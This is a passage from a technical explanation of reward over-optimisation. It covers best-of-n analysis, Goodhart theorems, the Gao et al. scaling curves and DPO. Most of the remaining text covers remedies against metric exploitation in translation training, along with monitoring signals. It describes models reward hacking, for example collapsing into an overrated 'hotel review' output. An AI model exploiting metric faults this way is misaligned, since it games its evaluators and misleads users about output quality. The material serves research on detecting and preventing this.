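Neither BLEURT experiment measured true quality at several stages of training, so neither can show when true quality peaked. Researchers often study this question without training. They draw n outputs from an unchanged model, keep the one with the highest proxy reward, and measure how its true quality changes as n grows. This procedure, best-of-n sampling, is easy to analyse because n alone sets the amount of optimisation.

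### A winner that is overrated but still better

Suppose the true quality of a random output follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The metric's error has the same distribution and is independent of quality, and the proxy reward is quality plus error, so its standard deviation is √2. The largest of ten standard normal values averages 1.54, so the output with the highest proxy reward out of ten has an expected proxy reward of 1.54 × √2 = 2.18. Quality and error have equal variance, so each contributes half of this on average, and the selected output's expected true quality is 1.09.

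The winner of 1,000 outputs has an expected proxy reward of 4.58 and an expected true quality of 2.29. The proxy overrates it by 2.29 points, up from 1.09 for the winner of ten. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. But the winner of 1,000 is also about twice as good as the winner of ten, so a widening gap between proxy reward and true quality is not evidence that optimisation is doing harm.

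A noisier proxy reward slows the improvement in true quality but doesn't reverse it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule that, for independent normal errors, the real share of the proxy gain equals the variance of quality divided by the total variance. If the error's standard deviation were three times that of quality, only a tenth of the gain would be real. The highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates would then have a proxy reward of 10.25 and a true quality of 1.02, still well above average.

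### What makes true quality fall

In the next example, the metric has a fault that adds 10 points to one output in 1,000. The table shows the winner's expected true quality if the fault affects outputs at random, and if it affects only outputs with a true quality of −2.

| n | No fault | Fault strikes at random | Fault strikes bad outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
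| 100 | 1.77 | 1.61 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.97 | −0.42 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 1.06 | −2.00 |

Only 1 per cent of sets of ten outputs contain a faulty score, so the fault hardly matters at that size. With 1,000 outputs, 63 per cent of sets contain at least one, and an output with a faulty score is almost always selected. If the fault occurs at random, the selected output is then often ordinary. True quality recovers a little at 10,000 because about ten outputs have the bonus, and the metric can again be used to pick a good one among them.

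Random errors can't push true quality below the average of unselected outputs, because higher quality always makes an output more likely to be selected. Quality can fall below that average only if the errors depend on quality, as in the last column. BLEURT's high scores for the hotel review are errors of this kind.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study proxy rewards whose errors are independent of quality and have no fixed maximum. The outcome depends on how quickly very large errors become rare. If they become rare as quickly as in a normal distribution, expected true quality keeps rising as the required proxy reward increases, provided quality has no upper limit. With heavy-tailed errors, very large values are more common than under any exponential distribution. If the error's tail is also sufficiently heavier than that of quality, an extreme proxy reward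 nearly always comes from an extreme error, and true quality returns to its starting level.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. One of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, gave approximately normal scores to 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. A search for texts with unusually high scores also found nothing extreme. Producing the highest-scoring text 1 per cent of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13. However, Kwa and colleagues think that errors in practice probably do depend on quality, and their guarantee for light tails doesn't cover that case.

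Dependence between the error and true quality can reverse the effect of the error's tail. In an example from *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), errors tend to be larger when quality is low, and true quality falls faster if the error has a lighter tail. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) is closer to the standard picture, in which heavier tails do more harm. Normal errors weaken the link between proxy and goal very slowly, while power-law errors can make the correlation negative.

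A metric can also do harm simply by being less consistent about bad outputs. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider questions with right and wrong answers, whose scores follow two normal distributions. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. With few samples, the difference in means decides this. With many, the wider distribution wins because it produces more extreme scores. If right answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, accuracy rises at first and eventually falls towards zero. The two maxima are level at roughly

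n* = exp( (μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2 · (σ_wrong − σ_right)²) )

Suppose right answers score 1 point higher on average than wrong ones, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. If wrong answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.25, n* is about 3,000. If it is 1.5, n* is about 7. The safe amount of optimisation therefore depends heavily on how much wrong answers' scores vary relative to right ones, which average agreement with human ratings hardly reflects. If wrong answers instead score higher on average but right ones vary more, accuracy first falls and then improves.

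*Best-of-Tails* (2026) reports that accuracy fell at large n on GSM8K and MATH, two sets of maths problems, and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs worst-case examples in which best-of-n falls short of the best achievable result by an amount that grows with √n times the reward model's error. With a well-chosen n, however, best-of-n is as good as any method at producing outputs that beat those of other models, according to *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026). Choosing n well is difficult without access to true quality.

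That would be easier if the curve always had a single peak. Khalaf and colleagues state as a theorem that, as n grows, expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. The theorem is too general as stated, because with the random fault in the table, true quality rises, falls and rises again, and capping it at some high value wouldn't change that. The result holds if average true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy reward increases, which is plausible for many metrics but not guaranteed.

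A bad output with a middling proxy reward can do harm in policy-gradient training but not in best-of-n selection, which returns only the highest-scoring output. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that if such an output's proxy reward is above the model's current average, the model may move towards it during training and stall there, even though better outputs have higher rewards.

### Measuring the amount of optimisation

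To compare best-of-n with training, one needs a measure that applies to both, and the usual choice is the KL divergence from the original model. Best-of-n has a convenient formula for it. Rank all possible outputs by proxy reward, and let u be the probability that a random output ranks no higher than a given one. For a single random output, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the winner of n, its density is n · uⁿ⁻¹, which is also the factor by which selection changes the probability of outputs at that rank. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor. Since log u averages −1/n for the winner,

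KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 1.40 for n = 10 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. Beyond that, each tenfold increase in n adds about 2.3.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound. If a model has only two possible outputs, both equally likely, the true value never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however large n is. The formula is accurate when there are so many possible outputs that the same one rarely appears twice in a set. A short sentence with a few obvious translations doesn't meet that condition.

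The KL divergence also limits how much reward a model can gain. If reward is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a model with a KL divergence of K can raise its average reward by at most σ√(2K). Best-of-1,000 has a KL divergence of 5.91, which gives a limit of 3.44 standard deviations, and it achieves 3.24.

For other reward distributions, the square-root bound is usually too high. For example, if the reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the largest possible gain is 0.5, reached at a KL divergence of 0.69, where the bound is 0.59. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) derive the exact gain of the ideal model that trades reward against a KL penalty. It equals the penalty weight times the sum of the KL divergences in each direction between the original and ideal models. In their tests on summarisation and safety, best-of-n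 came close to this limit, while two reinforcement-learning algorithms, GRPO and the older PPO, stayed well below it. They also show that the loss from using a proxy instead of the true reward grows as the proxy's error increases and as the penalty weakens.

### The curves from 2022

Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurements of over-optimisation. They needed the true quality at hundreds of points, and human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this "gold" model, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and used the labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model from the GPT-3 series against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

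In both cases, the gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves describe the gain:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

The constant α sets the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how quickly the improvement wears off. Each method and proxy has its own constants. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

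With invented constants α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n peaks at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4, or n of about 147. The gain is 1 at the peak, 0.95 at n = 1,000 and 0.66 at n = 60,000. It falls slowly because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. The peak for reinforcement learning is much more sensitive to the constants. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves that peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20.1.

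Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it up to n = 60,000. Their curve for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start, because its slope there is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted worse.

Larger reward models were harder to over-optimise. As their size grew, the constants changed smoothly and the predicted peak gold score rose. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted all sizes, so only β improved. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons brought an improvement, but training on the same comparisons four times did not.

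The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters started from a higher level and so gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score in that comparison. A KL divergence that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for another.

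Average scores change smoothly as the number of samples grows, but the gold score for a single prompt can swing widely. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score out of ten was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55.

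Gao and colleagues attribute the two constants to different kinds of error. Random error, as in the first example, affects α by making the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it can't explain a fall in the gold score. They think β comes mostly from outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores after the extra length has stopped helping.

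These experiments don't measure how the gold model's scores differ from human judgements. The proxies and the gold model also shared an architecture, so they may have had some of the same errors, which would make over-optimisation look milder than it is. The shape of the curves has remained more reliable than any particular number could, because the models are several generations old.

### Over-optimisation from stored pairs

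Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found the same rise and fall with DPO and similar losses, which don't use a separate reward model during training. They trained language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts from stored preference pairs, using DPO, IPO and SLiC. For each loss, they tried seven strengths of the constraint that keeps the model near its starting point. They measured true quality by having GPT-4 compare the summaries with human ones.

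As the constraint weakened, the win rate rose to a peak and then declined. Runs with weak constraints often performed best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the two outputs in a pair. SLiC behaved much like DPO, so its hinge loss isn't enough to prevent over-optimisation.

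The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fits these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the simpler best-of-n form, fits about equally well, so these data give no reason to prefer the logarithmic curve.

The derivation of DPO shows that the model's own probabilities imply a reward. This implied reward is learned from the stored pairs and can be wrong about other outputs in the same way as a separate reward model. Within each model size, neither the implied reward's accuracy on preference pairs nor the training loss predicted the win rate, so a team that tracks only these two measures would miss the point where the win rate peaks.

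The models, especially the smaller ones, exploited length among other features. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not remove the decline.

### How much data a given amount of optimisation needs

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons help, but they did not find a simple law for how much. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a law in which the achievable gain grows with the square root of whichever is smaller, log M or K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget.

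In a simplified model, every possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a prompt makes a random share p of the responses suitable. The data consist of M comparisons between pairs of responses, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or the prompt. The system uses these comparisons to pick a response, but it may move at most K away from a base policy that contains no information about the rewards. Its average gain, Δ, has two upper limits.

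The first comes from the budget. A standard inequality bounds the average of any quantity under a new distribution by the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average exponential of that quantity under the old one. Applied to t times the reward's distance from its mean, for any positive number t, it gives

t · Δ ≤ K + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t and choosing the best value, t = √(2K)/σ, gives Δ ≤ σ√(2K).

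The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and contain no information about the others, whose expected reward stays at the average. The system can therefore do no better than to pick the best of the compared responses that suit the prompt. There are at most 2pM of these on average, and the expected maximum of so many normal values gives

Δ ≤ σ√(2 · log(1 + 2pM))

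With σ = 1, p = 0.001 and 300,000 comparisons, the second limit is 3.58. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it only to 4.17. Aouad and colleagues also describe a way of choosing comparisons that comes within a constant factor of the combined limit. This factor is about √2 when data and budget are both large. The method compares every pair within a small group of responses, which gives their full ranking. Random mistakes in the labels lower the guaranteed gain but do not change the form of the law.

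The practical advice is to set the budget K to about log(pM), because a smaller budget leaves information unused and the data don't support a larger one. Doubling K would therefore require squaring pM, for example from 300 to 90,000.

However, the theory describes how high true quality can peak, but not how far it falls afterwards. The proxy in the proof is the average true reward given the comparisons, so on average it doesn't overrate the selected response. Optimising it too much brings no further gain but does no harm. Real reward models do overrate the responses they select, which the theory doesn't account for.

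Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold model. They generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and arranged each prompt's responses in 300 pairs, which gave 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated a pool of 8,192 responses and found the n at which best-of-n reached its highest gold score.

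For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks. A line in √M explained 80.3 per cent and a line in M 57.1 per cent, so the returns on data diminish fast. Across all proxy sizes, with and without label noise, √(log M) explained between 94.7 and 99.2 per cent. Reweighting the whole pool by proxy reward, instead of picking a single winner, gave similar results.

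The evidence for the square root is weaker. A straight line in log M explained 99.0 per cent of the variation for the smallest proxy, and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better than √(log M). Between M = 600 and M = 300,000, log M and √(log M) are almost linearly related, so the data can barely separate them. For the two larger proxies, however, Aouad and colleagues found a statistically significant advantage for the square root when the labels had no noise.

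Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the number of prompts grew with M, from 2 to 1,000. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons. Because n was free to reach its best value, the experiment tests the role of log M, not the claim that the smaller of log M and K decides. No language model was trained against the proxies, so the law still needs to be tested on the kind of training that Shu and colleagues did.

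### When the optimiser has no limit

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion using a related model. It gives a lower bound on how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain to remain safe under unlimited optimisation. The bound is the product of two factors. The first grows as safe outcomes become rarer, and the second is one divided by the chance that a capable system could bring about any particular outcome. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, on a scale with a maximum of 1, and optimising an unrelated objective would score about 0.01. The first factor is then about 2.3 bits. If each outcome is achievable in only one environment in a million, the proxy needs at least about 2.3 million bits.

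The theorem assumes that knowing the reward of one outcome doesn't help predict the reward of another. Learned metrics rely on the opposite, since BLEURT can rate a new sentence only because it resembles sentences it was trained on. A second version of the theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement can still be enormous.

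They also prove that weak optimisation can help even when the proxy contains very little information. For any positive number of bits, there is a proxy that gives better results than no optimisation when optimised to some limited strength. This fits the measured curves, in which true quality rises before it falls. But the theorem shows only that such a proxy exists, so it can't be used to find the right strength for a given metric.

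### Does a fixed candidate set limit the damage?

A fixed set contains only outputs that the original model could produce, so optimising over it sounds safer than searching through every possible sentence. For pure selection, this is true. Picking among the candidates A to E by proxy reward yields D, with a true quality of 0.30, and even the worst possible metric could do no more damage than choosing E, at −0.10. The distance is limited too. Always choosing one particular member of a set of N, instead of choosing uniformly at random, has a KL divergence of log N, and no way of choosing has more. For five candidates that is 1.61. (The best-of-n formula gives 0.81 for n = 5 because it measures the distance from the model itself, averaged over all the sets it might have generated.)

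The guarantee about the worst member weakens as the set grows. In the normal example, the worst of ten outputs has an average true quality of −1.54, and the worst of 1,000 has an average of −3.24.

A more useful limit is that best-of-n can make any type of output at most n times as common as it is under ordinary sampling. Suppose an English–German model produced a hotel review instead of a translation for one sentence in a million. Even if BLEURT scored the review higher than every translation, best-of-10 would output it for at most one sentence in 100,000.

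Refreshing the candidate set removes this limit. If a model learned to reproduce the winners of best-of-10 perfectly, each of its new outputs would be the best of ten outputs from the original model. The winner of a second round would then be the best of 100 such outputs, and the winner of a third round would be the best of 1,000.

| Rounds of best-of-10 | Equivalent n | Sentences translated as a hotel review |
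|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.001% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 7 | 10,000,000 | over 99.9% |

For several rounds the model's output seems almost unchanged, and then the review makes up most of it. A real update changes the model much less than a full round does, but a training run has thousands of updates, so a model can collapse as the BLEURT-trained one did even if it rarely wrote such reviews at first. Gao and colleagues found the same difference. The KL divergence of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of n, whereas in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, because each step starts from where the last one ended.

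Shu and colleagues held their candidates constant only within each update, so the limits apply to each update and not to the whole run. Keeping the same candidates throughout would avoid the compounding across updates, but it wouldn't restore the protection, because the trained model doesn't choose its output from the stored set. It searches all possible sentences, including many whose probability changed only as a side effect of training.

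Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested this directly with pairs that never changed, and quality still fell. They give the same reason as in their three-answer example, which is that the loss doesn't limit the probability of outputs outside the pairs, where nearly all possible outputs lie.

Free decoding can also turn a small change in probabilities into a complete change in output. In the earlier toy model with two outputs, a KL divergence of 0.51 was enough to make D as probable as A. Slightly beyond that point, D is more probable, so a search for the most probable translation always returns D.

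## Limiting over-optimisation and checking the result

Even with a stable loss and a fixed candidate set, a model can learn to produce outputs that the metric overrates, so developers add other limits. Some keep the model close to human translations or to its original behaviour, and others make the reward harder to exploit. Any of these limits can fail, so someone still has to check the output.

### Mixing in the ordinary training loss

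The simplest limit is to continue ordinary training alongside reward optimisation, by minimising a weighted sum:

L = λ · (risk loss) + (1 − λ) · (token-level loss)

The token-level loss is minus the average log probability of the tokens in the human reference. It rises steeply if the model starts to write text unrelated to the source. Suppose a collapse would raise the average BLEURT score by 0.1 but lower the average log probability of a reference token from −1.5 to −6. With λ = 0.6, the first change lowers the combined loss by 0.06 and the second raises it by 1.8, so training no longer favours the collapse.

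Edunov and colleagues compared several ways of combining the two losses on IWSLT'14, with five candidates per sentence.

| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Token-level loss only | 32.21 |
| Risk loss only | 32.45 |
| Random choice between the two for each sentence | 32.61 |
| Constrained combination | 32.79 |
| Weighted sum | 32.85 |

The weighted sum gave the token-level loss a weight of 0.3. The constrained version applied the risk loss to a sentence only if the model's token-level loss on that sentence was no higher than a fixed baseline model's, and otherwise applied the token-level loss. Both beat the risk loss alone by a clear margin. But BLEU was both the reward and the test metric, so the table shows only that mixing the losses helps a model reach a higher proxy reward.

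Yan and colleagues came closer to testing the effect on over-optimisation in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, where they added the token-level loss to the English–German training that had ended in the hotel review. With the best values of λ, 0.4 and 0.6, BLEU and BERTScore stayed level while the learned metrics rose. Before it collapsed, the BLEURT-only run had made larger gains in BLEURT, COMET and UniTE, but BLEU and BERTScore had fallen. Mixing the losses therefore gives up some of the gain on learned metrics, and nobody had human judges check whether that part of the gain reflected better translations.

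The method also needs references, and it pulls the model towards them even where the model's own translation is better.

### Combining metrics

Yan and colleagues also tried combining two metrics in the reward. A text that exploits a fault in BLEURT then earns little extra reward if it scores badly on the other metric. Training on BLEURT and BERTScore left word-level scores roughly unchanged and raised COMET and UniTE scores significantly. Training on BLEURT and COMET raised COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5 per cent, slightly more than training on COMET alone. With both combinations, the entropy of the translations returned to 11.55 bits, the same as for the references, so the model no longer repeated itself.

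Averaging metrics works only if they have different faults. MetricX and xCOMET both overrated Korean text that should have been Chinese, so averaging their scores could not have replaced the language check.

### Penalising distance from the original model

A KL penalty lowers the reward of outputs that have become more probable than they were under the original model, p₀:

penalised reward = R(Y) − β · log(p(Y | X) / p₀(Y | X))

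DPO starts from the same objective, whose ideal model multiplies each output's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(R(Y)/β). Because of the exponential, the result can be very sensitive to β. Suppose the original model writes a hotel review instead of a translation for one sentence in a million, the metric scores the review 0.7 higher than any translation, and all translations score the same. The ideal model then writes the review for about 0.1 per cent of sentences if β = 0.1, but for 55 per cent if β = 0.05.

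A penalty strong enough to prevent over-optimisation may also prevent real improvement. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters against much smaller reward models and measured true quality with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. To imitate disagreement between human raters, they reversed a quarter of the preference labels. With a single reward model, they needed a penalty weight of β = 0.2 to eliminate over-optimisation, which significantly lowered the final gold score. That value won't carry over to BLEURT, because the right β depends on the scale of the reward.

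### Stopping early

Because true quality usually rises before it falls, one can also stop training near the peak, but the peak is hard to find. Yan and colleagues got the hotel review by choosing the checkpoint with the highest BLEURT score, so the stopping rule has to use a signal other than the training reward.

A long run may be a warning sign of over-optimisation. Yan and colleagues list the number of updates each metric took to peak, for seven metrics or variants and six translation directions. In all seven runs that collapsed, the peak came after more than 1,000 updates. In the other runs it came within 800, except when they trained the English–Finnish model on BLEURT, which took 1,400 updates and lost half its BLEU score. A reward that keeps rising long after other metrics would have levelled off is a reason to look at the output. The threshold of 1,000 applies only to their learning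 rate and batch size, and the pattern is visible only in hindsight.

Stopping at the first drop in reward can be premature. In the max-margin example, the best-response reward fell sharply after one step but was above its starting value after three. Averages over thousands of sentences are smoother, but it still makes sense to wait for several bad measurements in a row before stopping.

### Ensembles of reward models

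Separately trained reward models tend to agree on familiar text and disagree on unusual text, so their disagreement can serve as a warning. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus the variance times a weight γ.

Suppose three versions of a metric give A scores of 0.62, 0.60 and 0.58, and D scores of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.30. The means are 0.60 and 0.65, as in the original table, so D ranks first by mean score. Ranking by the minimum score puts A first, 0.58 to 0.30. The variance penalty with γ = 1 also puts A first, because it leaves A at 0.60 and lowers D to 0.58.

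In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 samples, neither taking the minimum score across the reward models nor penalising the variance between their scores led to over-optimisation. Taking the plain mean did when the labels were noisy, because one model that overrates an output can pull up the average. In reinforcement learning with PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation but needed a KL penalty to eliminate it. A KL coefficient (β) of 0.01 was enough, a twentieth of what a single reward model required, and it did not notably reduce performance. Four or five models worked about equally well, and three did worse.

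This approach can fail because the models may share a fault. Coste and colleagues trained theirs from the same pretrained network on the same data. If every version of a metric scores the hotel review at about 0.86, the minimum is high, the variance is close to zero, and no penalty applies. Aouad and colleagues list ensembles among the methods that can reduce the harm, but one of the papers they cite, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), found that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it.

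Ensembles also need extra memory and computation. To avoid this, *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) looks for a way to estimate a single model's uncertainty instead. Shu and colleagues were already short of memory with a single copy of BLEURT.

### Pessimistic selection

In best-of-n selection, a larger n makes a good output more likely to be available, but it also exposes more of the metric's errors. Huang, Block and colleagues separate these two effects in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* with a method that multiplies each output's original probability by

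w(Y) = max(0, (R(Y) − t) / β)

The program draws N outputs and finds the threshold t at which the average weight is 1. It then draws new outputs one at a time, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts.

Suppose A to E are the only possible outputs and are equally likely. With β = 0.2, the threshold is 0.22, so the method never returns B or E. It returns D 43 per cent of the time, A 38 per cent and C 18 per cent. The expected true quality is 0.45, compared with 0.30 for always taking D. A smaller β makes the method greedier, and at β = 0.01 it would return D every time.

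This weighting is the exact solution to maximising reward minus a penalty on the χ² divergence, another measure of distance from the original model. For small changes, the χ² penalty is almost the same as the KL penalty. For large changes it is much stricter, because the weight grows in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially. In the hotel-review example with β = 0.05, the model would write the review for 15 sentences in a million under the χ² penalty, compared with 55 per cent under the KL penalty. The χ² penalty would suppress a rare, excellent translation just as strongly.

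Huang and colleagues prove that, with the right β, their method does as well as any method can in the worst case, up to a constant factor. Its shortfall grows in proportion to ε, the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the original model's outputs. Even with the best n, the worst-case shortfall of best-of-n is at least proportional to ε^(2/3). If ε = 0.001, ignoring other factors, the shortfall is 0.001 for their method and 0.01 for best-of-n. A KL penalty can also miss the better rate, whatever its β. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that correctly chosen pessimism strictly beats best-of-n in a simplified model with normally distributed outputs and a linear reward.

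On GSM8K maths problems, accuracy levelled off with pessimistic selection as N grew, but eventually fell with best-of-N. However, β still needs tuning, and its best value depends on the reward model's error, which is usually unknown.

The method chooses an output while the system is in use, so for translation it needs a metric that works without a reference, which rules out BLEURT. The method could instead choose which candidate to raise during training, but Huang and colleagues didn't test that.

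### When the training metric also grades the result

Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from automatic scores, which optimisation can distort. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*. It arises when developers use the same metric, or related ones, both to build a system and to evaluate it.

Pombal and colleagues measured it with minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which doesn't change the model's parameters. MBR decoding samples several translations of a sentence, uses a metric to score each one against the others as if they were references, and outputs the one with the highest average score. They drew 20 candidates per sentence from Tower-v2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter translation model. The table shows the results for English to Chinese. MetricX counts errors, so lower is better.

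| Metric used to select | COMET | BLEURT | COMETKiwi | MetricX | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 | 43.23 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 | 39.75 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 | 38.91 |
| chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 1.42 | 43.45 |

Every metric gives its highest score to the translations it helped select. Selecting by COMET also improved COMETKiwi and MetricX scores, but chrF fell by 3.5 points. Pombal and colleagues cite several studies in which people preferred MBR translations to ordinary ones, so some of the improvement may be real, but the averages don't show how much.

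They therefore looked at single sentences and compared two ways of improving on the 7-billion-parameter model. Switching to a model ten times as large moved COMET and chrF in the same direction for over 70 per cent of sentences. Selecting by COMET did so for about 63 per cent, and for about a third, COMET rose while chrF fell. These sentences account for the disagreement between the averages. Where chrF did not change, COMET still rose by almost 2 points on average. Without interference, a gain of that size would suggest that people prefer the new system about 95 per cent of the time.

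Selecting by BLEURT inflated COMET relative to chrF in the same way, though less strongly. Sentence scores from the two metrics correlate at 0.75, probably because the metrics have similar training data and architectures. Training on one and testing on the other is therefore a weaker check than it seems.

The WMT24 contest showed a similar distortion. A larger Tower model that selected its translations with COMET ranked first in every language pair by automatic metrics, but not by human ratings.

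Language models used as judges have the same problem. When Pombal and colleagues selected Chinese–English translations with Prometheus 2, an open model trained to grade text, the model's score for the translations rose from 3.54 to 4.06. But their COMET score fell from 81.58 to 80.78, and their chrF score fell from 49.80 to 46.99.

In reward optimisation, the metric influences the translations through the model's parameters. Pombal and colleagues expect this indirect interference to be weaker than direct selection. They tested one form of it by using a metric to select 80,000 training examples from a pool of 10 million. The metrics gave higher scores to models trained on data they had selected, but most also rated the selected data above a random sample. However, selecting data once is much milder than making thousands of updates towards a score, and they left preference training for future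 work. The hotel review suggests that indirect interference can be severe.

### Correcting the compromised score

Pombal and colleagues correct a compromised COMET score by predicting what it would have been without interference. Using translations from a system that did not use COMET, they train a random forest, an average of many small decision trees, to predict each translation's COMET score from its scores on other metrics. They then apply the forest to the compromised system's translations. If translations with similar chrF and MetricX scores normally get a COMET score of 0.85, a compromised translation with a score of 0.90 gets about 0.85 instead. The method needs no human ratings.

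They tested it on the Tower system from WMT24 in 11 language pairs. They measured soft pairwise accuracy, which compares a metric's confidence that one system is better than another with the confidence supported by human ratings. A value of 1 is perfect. All comparisons include the compromised system.

| Score | Against all systems | Against strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
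| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| COMET, corrected | 0.828 | 0.685 |

The correction made almost no difference overall and only a small difference in comparisons with strong systems, where the choice of metric matters most. Switching to another metric wouldn't have helped, because the uncorrected COMET score did at least as well as the others. chrF did worst, although it is the least related to COMET. It is useful for flagging possible over-optimisation but unreliable for deciding which system is better.

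A version that used only metrics with access to the reference, and learned from all the other systems, reached 0.866. But this was the best of 18 variants on the same test data, and a simple average of the same metrics, scaled sentence by sentence, reached 0.846. The inputs to the forest are also somewhat inflated, and the forest would not correct a fault that they all share. Nobody has yet tested the correction on a system trained by reward optimisation.

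### What to track during training

Because every remedy has gaps and the scores can mislead, a training run needs several signals that fail in different ways.

| Signal | Problem it reveals | Problem it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Best-response reward | Worse candidates moving into first place | Over-optimisation |
| Mean reward of the candidates | Little or no improvement across the set | A bad candidate in first place |
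| Rank of the top-reward candidate | A loss that does not reorder the candidates | Errors in the metric |
| Output length | Padding, duplication, omissions | Errors in text of normal length |
| Repeated outputs across inputs | One text used for many sources | Faults that vary with the source |
| An unrelated metric | Gains specific to the training metric | Faults that both metrics share |
| Blind human comparison | Large changes in true quality | Small changes and rare errors |

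All of these need held-out sentences and freshly generated candidates. The first measurement should come from the original model, to give a baseline.

**Reward and rank.** Best-response reward and mean reward belong in separate charts because they can move differently. In the first max-margin step, the best-response reward fell sharply, but the mean, weighted by model probability as in the risk loss, stayed at 0.33. The contrastive-margin loss raised the mean from 0.33 to 0.38, but the user still got A. In that case, the top-reward candidate, D, had climbed from fourth place to second, which shows that training was working but had stopped too soon. If model score and reward were unrelated, the top-reward candidate's average rank in a set of ten would be 5.5. Rank alone exaggerates small differences in reward, so it helps to also record the reward gap between the top-reward candidate and the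 model's top candidate.

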